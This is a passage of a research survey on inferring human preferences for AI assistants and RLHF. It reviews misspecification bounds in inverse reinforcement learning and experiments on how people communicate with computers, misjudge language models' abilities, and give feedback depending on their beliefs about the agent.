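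This works under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation task can break this condition. In their task, going up is best when the reward is low or high but not when it is in between.

For a person with false dynamics beliefs, they also showed that

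D ≤ 2 × A × R / (1 − γ)² × Δ

where A is the number of actions, R the largest reward, γ the weight on the next step's rewards relative to this one's, and Δ the largest total difference between the probabilities the person believes in and those the model assumes. With four actions, R at 1 and γ at 0.9, D is at most 800 × Δ. Moving a single percentage point of probability from one outcome to another makes Δ 0.02, so D could be as high as 16, which is far too large to guarantee anything useful. The real error may be much smaller, but a straight line can be very steep.

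The experiments were more encouraging. In grid worlds, simulated people underestimated a 30% chance of slipping or cared too little about the future. In the spacecraft game, they misjudged the thrusters or were still learning to play. Smaller errors in the learner's model of the person came with smaller errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues then recorded ten real players, who tended not to allow properly for gravity, and trained a program to imitate them. As the researchers moved the learner's model step by step from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the inferred reward improved, and no small error in the model led to a very inaccurate reward. But the learner had to infer only one number in each test, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad, which left little room for the stranger mistakes that are possible when a person wants many things.

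Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied which errors in a human model still leave the inferred reward usable. With the noisy-choice rule, the inferred reward still correctly ranks every possible way of behaving even if β is wrong. If the learner only needs to know the best way to behave, the rule also works for anyone who takes the best action more often than any other. But none of the standard models is robust to a wrong assumption about dynamics.

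That analysis counted any change in the ranking, however small, as a failure. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all behaviour identically. They found that with even the tiniest error in the assumed dynamics, the inferred reward can't be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one, a distance at which two rewards are nearly unrelated.

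For example, pressing a button might turn on either a red light or a green one. A person thinks each has a 50% chance and finds pressing the button mildly unpleasant, worth −1 whichever light comes on. The learner wrongly assumes that the person expects red 51% of the time. It can then explain their behaviour perfectly by inferring that red is worth −50 to them and green +50, because 0.51 × (−50) + 0.49 × 50 = −1. If it assumes 50.1% instead, values of −500 and +500 fit just as well, so a smaller error in the model allows more extreme rewards.

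The learner needn't choose such a reward, and a prior that favours modest values would make it less likely to do so. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidate rewards may help, if the true reward is still among them. Hong and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that only one reward fits the data best, an assumption that Skalse and Abate say is false in most real cases.

The two teams also measure error differently. One person might barely prefer tea and pick it 50.25% of the time, while another barely prefers coffee and picks tea 49.75% of the time. A learner that confuses them makes a tiny error by Hong and colleagues' measure but the largest possible error by Skalse and Abate's, because it has reversed the ranking. Which measure is better depends on how the inferred reward is used. A machine that searches hard for the highest-scoring behaviour will act on the ranking, however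 weak the preference behind it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) continues this work and aims to determine how much error designers must remove before they can trust the inferred reward.

### Where the curse of knowledge fits

Unlike the bias in Hong and colleagues' negative result, the curse of knowledge doesn't depend on which requests an assistant sees, and it isn't random noise.

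Suppose a user has a want of strength θ, mentioning it takes effort k, and the assistant knows nothing about it. If the user thinks there is a probability w that the assistant already knows, they expect to gain (1 − w) × θ − k by mentioning it. An assistant that assumes w is 0 thinks the user expects to gain θ − k. It can fit the user's behaviour perfectly, but only by inferring a strength of (1 − w) × θ. With w at 0.4, the rough value from the vanishing shadow experiment, the assistant infers a strength of 6 for a want of strength 10, and more data only makes it more certain of that estimate.

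This case meets the log-concavity condition as long as the user is neither almost certain to mention the want nor almost certain not to. Hong and colleagues' positive result therefore fits it better, and the error shrinks steadily as the assumed w approaches the real one. But the bound is reassuring only when the model is already nearly right. In the overnight flight example, the assistant expected people who hate such flights to say so 90% of the time, but they did so only 34% of the time. That also breaks Skalse and Abate's looser condition, because speaking up was the best action and most of these users didn't do it. With these percentages, the condition fails once more than half of these users think the assistant knows.

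If w were the same for every want, the assistant would underestimate them all by the same proportion and still rank them correctly. In practice, w will vary. A user may be 80% sure that the assistant knows they dislike overnight flights, because they once told the company's app, but only 10% sure that it knows they want more legroom. If the dislike has a strength of 10 and the wish for legroom has a strength of 5, the assistant will infer strengths of 2 and 4.5, and give up a daytime flight to get more legroom. To avoid this, it would need an estimate of w for each topic, but the estimates from psychology come from people judging what other people know.

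## Egocentric communication with computer partners (2001 to 2026)

Users may treat machines differently from other people. In early studies, people tended to regard computers and robots as poor listeners and made an extra effort to help them.

Fischer and Moratz, in *From Communicative Strategies to Cognitive Modelling*, studied how people talk to robots to find out what a robot needs to understand. In related studies between 2001 and 2006, Fischer and others had people direct a robot towards objects on the floor. According to Loy and Demberg (2023), in *Perspective Taking Reflects Beliefs About Partner Sophistication*, participants in one study gave nearly all their directions from the robot's point of view, and some got up from their chairs to see the scene from its position. In another, they often described the route step by step instead of naming the goal with an instruction such as "drive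 up to the right cube". People took less trouble over a robot that seemed more capable because it could speak, and gave it more varied instructions, some from their own point of view.

### Copying a computer's words

*Linguistic alignment between people and computers* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2010) describes a series of experiments on word choice in which participants typed the names of pictures for an unseen partner and picked out pictures that the partner named. Some participants thought the partner was a person and others thought it was a computer, but it was always the same scripted program. In one experiment, participants named an object twice with the usual word, such as "bench", and both times saw the partner pick the right picture. The partner then used a less natural word for it, such as "seat". When participants named the object again, they switched to the partner's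 word 67% of the time if they thought the partner was a computer, compared with 15% if they thought it was a person.

*The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2011) describes five experiments on how people copy a partner's words. Participants copied more when they thought the partner was a computer than when they thought it was a person. Politeness can't easily explain this difference, since people should be at least as polite to a person as to a computer. Branigan and colleagues concluded that participants doubted whether the computer would understand them. In another experiment, everyone thought the partner was a computer. Half saw a start-up screen for a "Basic version" with a 1987 copyright date and a review praising its low price, while the others saw a screen for an expensive "Advanced version". Participants copied the basic version's words more,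 although the two versions behaved identically and never made a mistake.

Good performance did little to change participants' first impression of the computer. They copied a computer more than a person even when they could see that it understood them. In a similar experiment with a supposedly human partner, participants who could see that a "non-native speaker" understood them copied that partner no more than they copied a native speaker. If users of AI assistants behave like this, their beliefs about what a product can do may depend as much on how it looks as on how well it has worked for them.

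Copying a word takes almost no effort, however, so these experiments show which words people consider safe, not how much they would bother to explain. The effect also doesn't always appear. *Let's Talk about Dialogue* summarises experiments with spoken conversation in which people copied computers and humans equally. They also copied a robotic voice no more than a natural one, although they had rated it as less competent. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes three experiments by Dunn and Cai (2025), who counted the unnecessary words people typed, such as "blue" in "the blue square" when there was only one square. People typed more of these words for a computer than for a person in only one of the three experiments.

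### Whose left and whose right

Loy and Demberg tested listeners. Participants looked down on a virtual table, with their own avatar on one side and their partner's either next to it or opposite. The partner asked for things in a recorded voice, for example "Give me the stapler on the right" when there were two staplers. If the partner sat opposite, the participant had to decide whose right the partner meant. Taking the partner's viewpoint requires some effort. In the first experiment, people who usually took it were about 30% slower when the partner sat opposite, while people who relied on their own viewpoint were not clearly slower.

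The first two experiments, in 2021, compared a supposedly human partner with a computer. The third, in May 2022, compared two computers. One had an old-fashioned start-up screen and a crude synthetic voice, while the other looked modern and had a better voice. The table shows how many participants consistently chose one viewpoint when the partner sat opposite. The rest switched between the two viewpoints.

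| Wording | Partner | Participants | Own viewpoint | Partner's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | Human | 134 | 81% | 13% |
| Left or right | Computer | 140 | 89% | 9% |
| Front or back | Human | 99 | 8% | 86% |
| Front or back | Computer | 121 | 31% | 64% |
| Both kinds | Dated computer | 138 | 38% | 22% |
| Both kinds | Modern computer | 146 | 60% | 13% |

(Loy and Demberg print 56% for the modern computer, but their count of 88 out of 146 gives 60%.)

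Listeners were therefore more egocentric with a computer than with a human, and more so with a modern computer than with a dated one. The difference in the first experiment was borderline (p = 0.06), while the other two differences were clear. In Loy and Demberg's statistical model of the individual choices, a computer partner multiplied the odds of choosing the object from one's own viewpoint by about 5.4 in the first experiment and 2.7 in the second, compared with a human one. The modern computer multiplied them by about 2.4 compared with the dated one. But the model also includes trials in which both avatars sat on the same side, and there was no sign in it that the partner mattered more when they sat opposite each other. The shares in the table are easier to interpret because they come only from trials in which the two viewpoints differed.

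The wording mattered far more than the type of partner. Changing "left" and "right" to "front" and "back" reduced the share of egocentric listeners by 58 percentage points with a computer and 73 with a human, whereas the type of partner changed it by 8 to 23 points. People find left and right harder to work out from someone else's position. This fits the proposal by Hawkins and colleagues that people consider a partner's view only to the extent that doing so is worth the effort.

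Loy and Demberg offer a similar explanation for the effect of the partner. If listeners expect a capable computer to describe things from their viewpoint, they have no reason to work out the computer's. However, Duran and colleagues had found the opposite in 2011. In their similar task, listeners took a computer's viewpoint more often than a person's. Loy and Demberg think people's expectations of computers rose in the ten years between the studies. Duran and colleagues also used more trials in which the viewpoints differed, which may have made people more considerate in general, but this wouldn't explain why the difference between computer and human partners reversed. The third experiment only partly supports the explanation based on expectations, because even with the dated computer, only 22% of listeners consistently took its viewpoint, compared with 52% in the 2011 study.

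The third experiment is also the most convincing because it did not exclude people for doubting that their partner or the interaction was real, and it kept 284 of 302 participants. In the first experiment, Loy and Demberg excluded 175 of 524 recruits for such doubts. The questions about this were meant mainly for people with a supposedly human partner, so the people left in that group may have been unusually trusting. The third experiment's weakness is that participants found the dated computer's voice slightly harder to understand, so they may have listened more carefully for that reason and not because they thought the computer less capable.

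All three experiments took place before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They also measured how listeners interpret directions in space, whereas a user giving instructions to an AI system is a speaker and usually leaves out facts.

### Able to, but not expected to

A later experiment from the same group suggests that people can think a system capable and still not interpret its messages as they would an adult's. Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024), in *Capable but not cooperative?*, gave 40 people the game they had used to compare adult and child speakers, in which the message "red" was ambiguous, and told them that ChatGPT had chosen the messages. The red square, which a careful speaker would have meant, received an average of 60 points out of 100, compared with about 71 for an adult speaker and about 57 for a four-year-old.

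Participants therefore read ChatGPT's messages almost as literally as a small child's. Yet when the researchers explained the reasoning and asked how likely it was that ChatGPT could do it, the average answer was 4.05 out of 5. Most of those who answered 5 had earlier read its messages literally.

Some participants probably hadn't thought of the inference until the researchers explained it. Mayn and colleagues also suggest that people may think ChatGPT *can* choose its words carefully without assuming that it *does*. They think people may have expected more from the computer in the table experiments because its makers could have built it to take the listener's viewpoint. If so, people's beliefs about a system's abilities have at least two parts, what it could do and what it will do without being asked, and only the second should make people explain less.

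### Speakers who talk to a tool

In 2023, Paola Peña and colleagues tested speakers using a grid of drawings, some of which only the speaker could see. As with the triangles in Horton and Keysar's experiment, speakers were egocentric if they said "the small bone" when only they could see a larger one. According to Mayn and colleagues, speakers considered a human partner's view more than a computer's. The difference disappeared when the researchers presented the computer as a collaborator that shared the speaker's goal and was separate from the software running the experiment. According to the announcement *IJHCS article published!*, people who saw the computer as a tool were more egocentric than those who saw it as a dialogue partner.

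Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, used the same task to test whether a hesitant voice would make people more considerate. They expected an agent that said "uh" and "um" to remind speakers of its limits. They report 61 participants, but their two groups total 56. People rated the fluent agent less competent after the game than before, while their ratings of the hesitant agent hardly changed.

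Speakers said "small" almost as often when only they could see the larger object as when both partners could, so they were often egocentric. Jacka and colleagues report that hesitation appeared to increase egocentrism, contrary to their prediction, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero. The estimated gap between shared and hidden objects was the same for both agents. Speakers got no feedback on whether the agent had understood them, so they had little reason to change how they spoke.

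In this task, an egocentric speaker says one word too many, which rarely does any harm. An AI assistant has more trouble when people disregard its perspective and leave something out. Loy and Demberg mention a 2014 study by Carlson and colleagues that is closer to this case. When describing an object's location, people used fewer words for a robot avatar than for a human one and took their own viewpoint more often. But other studies of speakers have found no difference between robots and humans, or the opposite effect.

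### Playing with a real model

The computers in most of these experiments followed a script, so they couldn't misunderstand anyone. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead used GPT-5.2, a language model that can also process images. A director described 12 baskets in order, and a matcher had to find them and arrange them in the same order. The two could chat freely and played four rounds with the same baskets. Participants knew their partner might be a person or an AI, but the researchers didn't tell them which.

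| Director and matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Change per round | Words used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 32 | 80% | +4 points | Few, and fewer each round |
| Human and AI | 22 | Lowest of the four | No clear change | Most of the four, with no clear fall |
| AI and human | 17 | 85% | −15 points | About twice as many as human pairs, with no clear fall |
| AI and AI | 18 | About 90% | −5 points | About three times as many as human pairs, with no clear fall |

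Human pairs developed shorthand. One pair ended up calling a basket the "scary rodent", and another referred to "the one we worked hard on last time". In human-AI pairs, the human did most of the adapting. In one conversation, the AI kept asking whether a rabbit-shaped basket was the one with "little feet", so the human director began to mention the feet. In the last round, the human left out the red eyes, but the AI brought them up again. When the AI was the director, it kept adding new details to descriptions that had already worked. Some human matchers asked it questions at first, then gave up.

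Accuracy also fell because the AI sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order or described the wrong basket. Zeng and colleagues had also turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning to make it respond faster. When they turned it on for pairs of AIs, accuracy was between 83% and 100% in every round, although they ran each version at most twice. The results may therefore reflect that setting more than what language models can do.

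Human directors used about 100 more words per round to describe the baskets to an AI than to a person. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, also found that people wrote longer messages to an AI, GPT-5, in a game with abstract figures. Nobody told these participants what their partner was either, but 83% of those who played with GPT-5 guessed that it was an AI. Accuracy rose from 54% to only about 70% in human-AI pairs, and from 81% to 93% in human pairs, who also cut their descriptions from 20 words to 6. People may have written more to the AI because they could see it failing, because its own descriptions were long, or because they expect less of any machine. These studies can't separate these explanations.

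In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to write short descriptions based on comparisons, such as "leaping dancer". Messages in mixed pairs became as short as those in human pairs, and 59% of participants now thought their partner was human. Accuracy improved but remained well below human pairs' accuracy. A system can therefore seem like a good partner without understanding people as well as a good partner would. However, the average message length includes the AI's own messages, so it doesn't show whether people wrote shorter messages to this version.

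### Do people tell a capable system less?

Loy and Demberg's third experiment is the best evidence that people become more egocentric when a computer partner seems more capable, but it concerns listeners. The older studies are consistent with this, since people made more allowances for a robot that couldn't speak and a computer from 1987. The games with real models are also consistent with it if people wrote more because the AI played badly. However, people rated ChatGPT as highly capable and still didn't expect it to choose its words as an adult would, and the computer's role made a difference in Peña's study. People probably make less effort for a machine when they expect it to do the work for them, but the evidence that they then leave facts out of their instructions is indirect.

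None of these experiments had people explain the same task to a language model and to a person who knew equally little, then counted the facts they left out. Two studies from late 2026 come close. *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026) analysed what people leave unsaid in 750 instructions for physical tasks, but it asked them to write as if to another person. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) studied the reverse case, in which an AI sent people incomplete alerts during a task under time pressure. People's first click was right 92.7% of the time, although the alert alone would have led them to a right answer only 29% of the time. People could clearly fill in what the AI left out, but this doesn't show whether they expect an AI to do the same for them.

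Such an experiment would also need to separate what people think the system knows from what they think it can work out. The earlier formula for what a user expects to gain by mentioning a want of strength θ, (1 − w) × θ − k, allows only for the probability w that the assistant already knows about it. If the user also thinks there is a probability g that an assistant that doesn't know will work it out anyway, the expected gain becomes

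(1 − w) × (1 − g) × θ − k

With w at 0.4 and g at 0.5, a user with a want of strength 10 behaves like someone with a want of strength 3 who expects no help. An assistant that allows for w but not g will infer a strength of 5. It can't detect this error from the user's silence, because only the product of (1 − w) and (1 − g) affects what the user says. Researchers could separate w from g by telling some participants that the assistant has read their travel history, and others only that it is very good at guessing what travellers want.

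## What people wrongly think language models know and can do (2024 to 2026)

How much users tell an assistant depends partly on how much they think it can work out for itself. Researchers have mostly measured a closely related belief, people's estimates of how likely a language model is to answer a question correctly. These estimates are often wrong, but not always too high.

### Judging a model by what people find hard

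Someone who can solve a difficult equation can almost certainly do simple sums. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people expect the same of a language model. They took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and measured the difficulty of each by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, answered 82% of them correctly, and its error rate was about the same on questions people found easy as on those they found hard.

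Next, 911 people each looked at ten questions and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered each one correctly, with a bonus for accuracy. Their average estimate of 80% was almost exactly right, but they overestimated ChatGPT on easy questions (about 90% for the easiest) and underestimated it on hard ones (about 65% for the hardest). Another 222 people made estimates for a randomly chosen person instead. As the questions got harder, their estimates fell about twice as steeply as those for ChatGPT. However, the most optimistic tenth of this group gave estimates very similar to those for ChatGPT, so people may have treated ChatGPT as a person who is good at mathematics.

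A current model would answer nearly all of these school questions correctly, so the same estimates would now be too low at every level of difficulty. The finding about how people reach their estimates still holds.

### Why an easy mistake counts for too much

Dreyfuss and Raux explain the estimates with the kind of model examiners use to score school tests. In this model, each test-taker has a single level of ability, and able test-takers rarely fail easy questions. Suppose a system is equally likely to be able or weak, and a user expects the following (the numbers are invented).

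| What the user sees | How often an able system does this | How often a weak system does this | Chance that the system is able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy question | 5% | 30% | 14% |
| Fails a hard question | 40% | 80% | 33% |
| Answers an easy question | 95% | 70% | 58% |
| Answers a hard question | 60% | 20% | 75% |

Suppose the system's mistakes don't depend on how hard a question is for people. An able system fails 10% of all questions and a weak one fails 30%. Any failure should lower the chance that the system is able from 50% to 25%. The user in the table overreacts to a failure on an easy question and underreacts to a failure on a hard one.

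To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux showed people one of ChatGPT's answers and asked them to revise their estimate of how likely it was to answer another question correctly. Failure on a typical easy question lowered estimates about 5 percentage points more than failure on a typical hard one. Success on a hard question raised estimates about 13 points more than success on an easy one. People were therefore more prone to be overly impressed by a hard success than overly put off by an easy failure.

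In a field experiment, strange mistakes put people off Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice and sometimes answers the wrong question. Dreyfuss and Raux give the example of a parent who asks which car seat to buy. Advice on baby food would be as useless as advice on where to install the seat, but much stranger, because a person might misread the question as being about installation. In the experiment, 905 current or expecting parents saw real mistakes of one kind or the other, which other parents had rated equally useless. Confidence in Dewey fell 80% more after the stranger mistakes. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who saw the stranger mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others. Yet most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so a strange mistake was poor evidence about its other answers.

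### Why experience may not correct the belief

Users may not notice such errors even after enough practice, and Dreyfuss and Raux showed why with two sets of questions. People correctly answered 78% of the easy questions and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI correctly answered 66% of each set. The best choice is therefore to give the AI only the hard questions.

Take someone who has watched the AI answer many questions of both kinds, but who believes that its success depends on a single ability and on human difficulty. In a standard formula for scoring tests,

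ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

where p is the chance of a correct answer. No single ability gives 66% on both sets. The one that fits best gives 90% on the easy set and 42% on the hard set. Both figures are higher than the human ones, so this person will use the AI for everything. Watching it answer more questions will make their estimate of its ability more precise, but the formula will still be wrong.

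A person who expects very little of the AI may never use it, and so never see evidence that would change their mind. Dreyfuss and Raux proved that someone who predicts the AI's performance entirely from how hard tasks are for humans will settle on using it for everything or for nothing.

Real people did better than that. In the experiment, 117 participants chose between the AI and a person 60 times, and saw each time whether their pick had answered correctly. They then decided who should answer ten more easy questions and ten more hard ones. When the researchers named the AI Morgan and presented it as humanlike, 34% of participants used it for everything, while 55% correctly used it for the hard questions only. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", the figures were 15% and 73%. Using the AI for everything would produce 13.2 correct answers out of 20 on average, compared with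 14.4 for the best choice, so the mistake lowered the score only slightly and was perhaps hard to notice.

In an earlier sample of 309, people were also less likely to use the AI for everything when it was a black box, but they were no more likely to make the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of these participants had misjudged which questions people find hard, so the researchers told the later participants which set of questions was at grade-school level and which was at high-school level.

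### From one answer to the next

People treat a model's answer as evidence about some questions but not others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied what they call the *human generalization function*. It describes how likely a person thinks a model is to answer one question correctly after the person sees how it answered another. Respondents estimated this likelihood for the first question, saw an unnamed model's answer to the second, and then revised their estimate.

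For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate at all. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used more of those. They collected 18,972 examples from 79 kinds of task. BERT could then predict fairly well when people would revise an estimate. Its predicted chance of a revision averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a right answer to a basic colour question hardly affected the predicted belief about a chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to change it. This fits Dreyfuss and Raux's account of easy failures.

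Such inferences can make a better model less reliable in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user may correctly conclude that the first model is good only for arithmetic, but wrongly conclude that the second can do all mathematics. If the user has ten questions in each of the three subjects, they ask the first model only the ten arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. They ask the second model all thirty, and it gets ten wrong. The second model still gives ten more right answers than the first, so the user is worse off with it only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

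Vafa and colleagues compared eight language models, using BERT to predict how confident people would be that each model would answer a question correctly. Their score, from 0 to 1, is higher when people are confident in answers that turn out right and doubt answers that turn out wrong. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 came first with 0.569, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, came last with 0.466. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much, as it might for a user who won't rely on a model unless they are 99% sure, GPT-4 came last with 0.379 and Alpaca first with 0.392. GPT-4 gives more right answers, which make people more confident in it even on questions it will get wrong.

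This reversal suggests that people are no better at spotting a strong model's mistakes than a weak model's, but it doesn't show that they would be better off with the weak model. With such a heavy weight on mistakes, the score depends almost entirely on people's average doubt about answers that turn out wrong, and this differed by only one or two percentage points between the models. Vafa and colleagues also scaled the score so that a model gets almost no credit for making fewer mistakes.

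### What people conclude from an explanation

Participants in those studies judged an answer they hadn't seen, but users normally see the answer and often an explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read a model's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was right. They compared these estimates with the model's *internal confidence*, the probability the model assigns to its answer, which users don't normally see.

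They used two measures. *Calibration error* is the average difference between confidence and the share of answers that are right. If people are 90% sure of a group of answers and 60% of those answers are right, the error for that group is 30 points. *Discrimination* is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The *calibration gap* is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's, and the *discrimination gap* is the same difference for discrimination.

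| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| People, usual explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| People, matched wording | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| **Discrimination (higher is better)** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 75% | 75% | 78% |
| People, usual explanations | 59% | 60% | 59% |
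| People, matched wording | 69% | 65% | 69% |

With the usual explanations, people mostly overestimated the models and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling the difference. The overestimates may be smaller in everyday use, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o mini answered 63% of the chosen questions correctly, compared with 85% of a larger sample.

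In the "matched wording" rows, explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", depending on the model's internal confidence. This closed 71% of the calibration gap for GPT-3.5 and 48% for PaLM 2. With GPT-4o mini, people ended up better calibrated than the model. The discrimination gap shrank by a third to two thirds.

These figures come from a simulation. Participants saw the three wordings regardless of the model's confidence, and Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which the wording happened to match the confidence. They also chose the cut-offs between the three confidence levels to give the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the calibration error for GPT-3.5 was 20.3 rather than 15.0, which is still an improvement on 26.4. Matched wording did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions,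 since few of them knew enough to correct the model when it was unsure.

The remedy also depends on the model's confidence being accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that language models were overconfident about which tasks they could solve, and stayed overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. An assistant that stated that confidence would pass the overestimate on to the user.

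### Trust that carries over to unrelated tasks

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated assistant on three tasks in random order. They scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants either accepted the assistant's answer or gave their own, then learned the right answer and estimated the assistant's chance of being right next time.

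Participants whose estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher than others' at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher, or 4 in a simpler analysis. So if one person ends a task thinking the assistant is right 90% of the time and another thinks 30%, they would start the next about 18 points apart, even if the tasks are unrelated.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over of beliefs between tasks as irrational, which seems too strict. A system that is good at one task may well be good at another, and participants could not have known that the researchers had set the three accuracies separately. The experiment shows that people carry beliefs over, but not that they do so too much.

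Participants were also slow to change their estimates of the assistant's accuracy. Before each task, they said how much one more right or wrong answer would change their estimate. From this, Biswas and colleagues calculated how far Bayes' rule would move each estimate, and participants moved theirs only about half as far. An expectation brought from another task may therefore last for some time, whether it is too high or too low. Such expectations also affect behaviour, because people accepted the assistant's answers more often when they thought it was more accurate.

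### Models that guess and models that admit they don't know

Expectations formed with one assistant are also a poor guide to another. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured how often models guess when they don't know the answer to a factual question. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed 4% of the time, its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, 11%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 50% (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59% of the time (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

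Suppose two assistants each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. The first guesses on 59% of the questions it doesn't know, so it gives about 24 wrong answers, admits ignorance on the other 16, and is right 72% of the time when it answers. The second guesses on only 4% of the questions it doesn't know, so it gives about 2 wrong answers and is right 97% of the time when it answers. A user who switches from the second to the first and keeps the same expectations will overestimate its accuracy by about 25 percentage points, and one who switches the other way will underestimate it by as much.

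How much a model knows is a poor guide to how often it guesses. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the same test, so users may be right that it knows a great deal but still wrongly expect it to tell them when it doesn't know something. A learner that assumes all users have the same level of trust will be wrong about many of them, because their expectations depend on which assistants they have used.

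### General ability and knowledge of the user

All of these studies used tasks with checkable answers. They measured what people think a model can do and what facts they think it knows, but not what they think it knows about users' own circumstances or wishes. A user who correctly believes that an assistant is excellent at planning trips can still wrongly believe that it knows which airport is nearest to them.

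The two may be connected. For a human travel agent, remembering that a customer hates overnight flights is much easier than finding the best of a thousand routes. If people judge assistants by what humans find easy, an excellent itinerary will make them more confident that the assistant also remembers what they dislike. That confidence would give them less reason to mention it, adding to the effect of the curse of knowledge. No study here tested this, and the evidence that people judge AI by what humans find difficult comes mainly from mathematics.

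There is some evidence that beliefs about how an assistant works affect how much people tell it. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 students use Microsoft's assistant Copilot to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. Some gave as much detail as they could because they thought a detailed request gets a detailed answer. Others split the task into several short requests because they thought Copilot misses details in long ones. When Copilot didn't give the students what they wanted, they often blamed their own wording, so its failures may not have lowered their opinion of it much.

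The study had too few participants to measure how common each belief is, but it shows that a long request may reflect a user's theory about the software rather than strong preferences.

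## Experiments showing that beliefs about the agent change the feedback people give (2025 and 2026)

Ratings and corrections can also depend on what people believe about a system. Gong and Zhang's study of coffee robots suggested this, but its raters formed their beliefs from the robots' appearance. A stronger test randomly varies what people believe and checks whether their feedback changes. Dandekar and colleagues did this with beliefs about how well a car drives. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) did it with beliefs about whether the ground is slippery, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*.

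### Three ways to score a clip

A labeller who trains a car or a robot often compares two short clips of its behaviour. For two options, the noisy-choice rule gives

P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (S₁ − S₂)))

where S₁ and S₂ are the clips' scores. Researchers have proposed three scores.

| Model | Score S of a clip |
|---|---|
| Return | Σ γᵗ × r(t) |
| Regret | Σ γᵗ × A\*(s, a) |
| Belief | Σ γᵗ × A_b(s, a) |

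Each sum runs over the steps t of the clip, r(t) is the reward at step t, and γ again gives later rewards less weight. A is the *advantage* of taking action a in situation s:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the expected total reward if the agent takes this action and then behaves as usual. V is the expected total if it behaves as usual from the start. Usual behaviour means perfect behaviour for A\*, and for A_b it means how the labeller imagines the agent will behave after training.

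Most RLHF work has used the return model, which predicts preferences from only the total reward within each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can give wrong predictions. If every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, a clip of two steps towards the goal and a clip of two steps away from it both have a return of −2. The return model therefore predicts an even split, although nearly everyone would prefer the first clip. It also predicts that people will favour buying a lottery ticket if the ticket happens to win. The paper proposed the regret model instead, which better predicted people's choices between clips of a delivery vehicle. The rewards learned from those choices with the regret model also led to better behaviour.

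But, as with the cliff road, the regret model goes wrong if the agent won't be perfect. Dandekar and colleagues adapted a simpler example from Knox and colleagues. An agent can take a safe action, which leads to a payoff of 0, or a risky one, which leads to a second choice. There, the right move earns +10 and the wrong one −10. The labeller sees only the first step of each path, and neither first step earns anything. If the agent makes the wrong move with probability p, the risky path is worth

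10 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 10 − 20p

This is positive only if the agent errs less than half the time. With β at 0.2, the three models make different predictions.

| Model | Value of risky path minus safe path | Chance that the labeller prefers the risky path |
|---|---|---|
| Return | 0 | 50% |
| Regret | 10 | 88% |
| Belief, labeller expects 10% errors | 8 | 83% |
| Belief, labeller expects 70% errors | −4 | 31% |

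The labeller who expects a 10% error rate will usually steer an agent that errs 70% of the time onto a path that loses 4 on average. The labeller who expects a 70% error rate will usually steer an agent that errs 10% of the time away from a path worth 8.

### How much a wrong belief can cost

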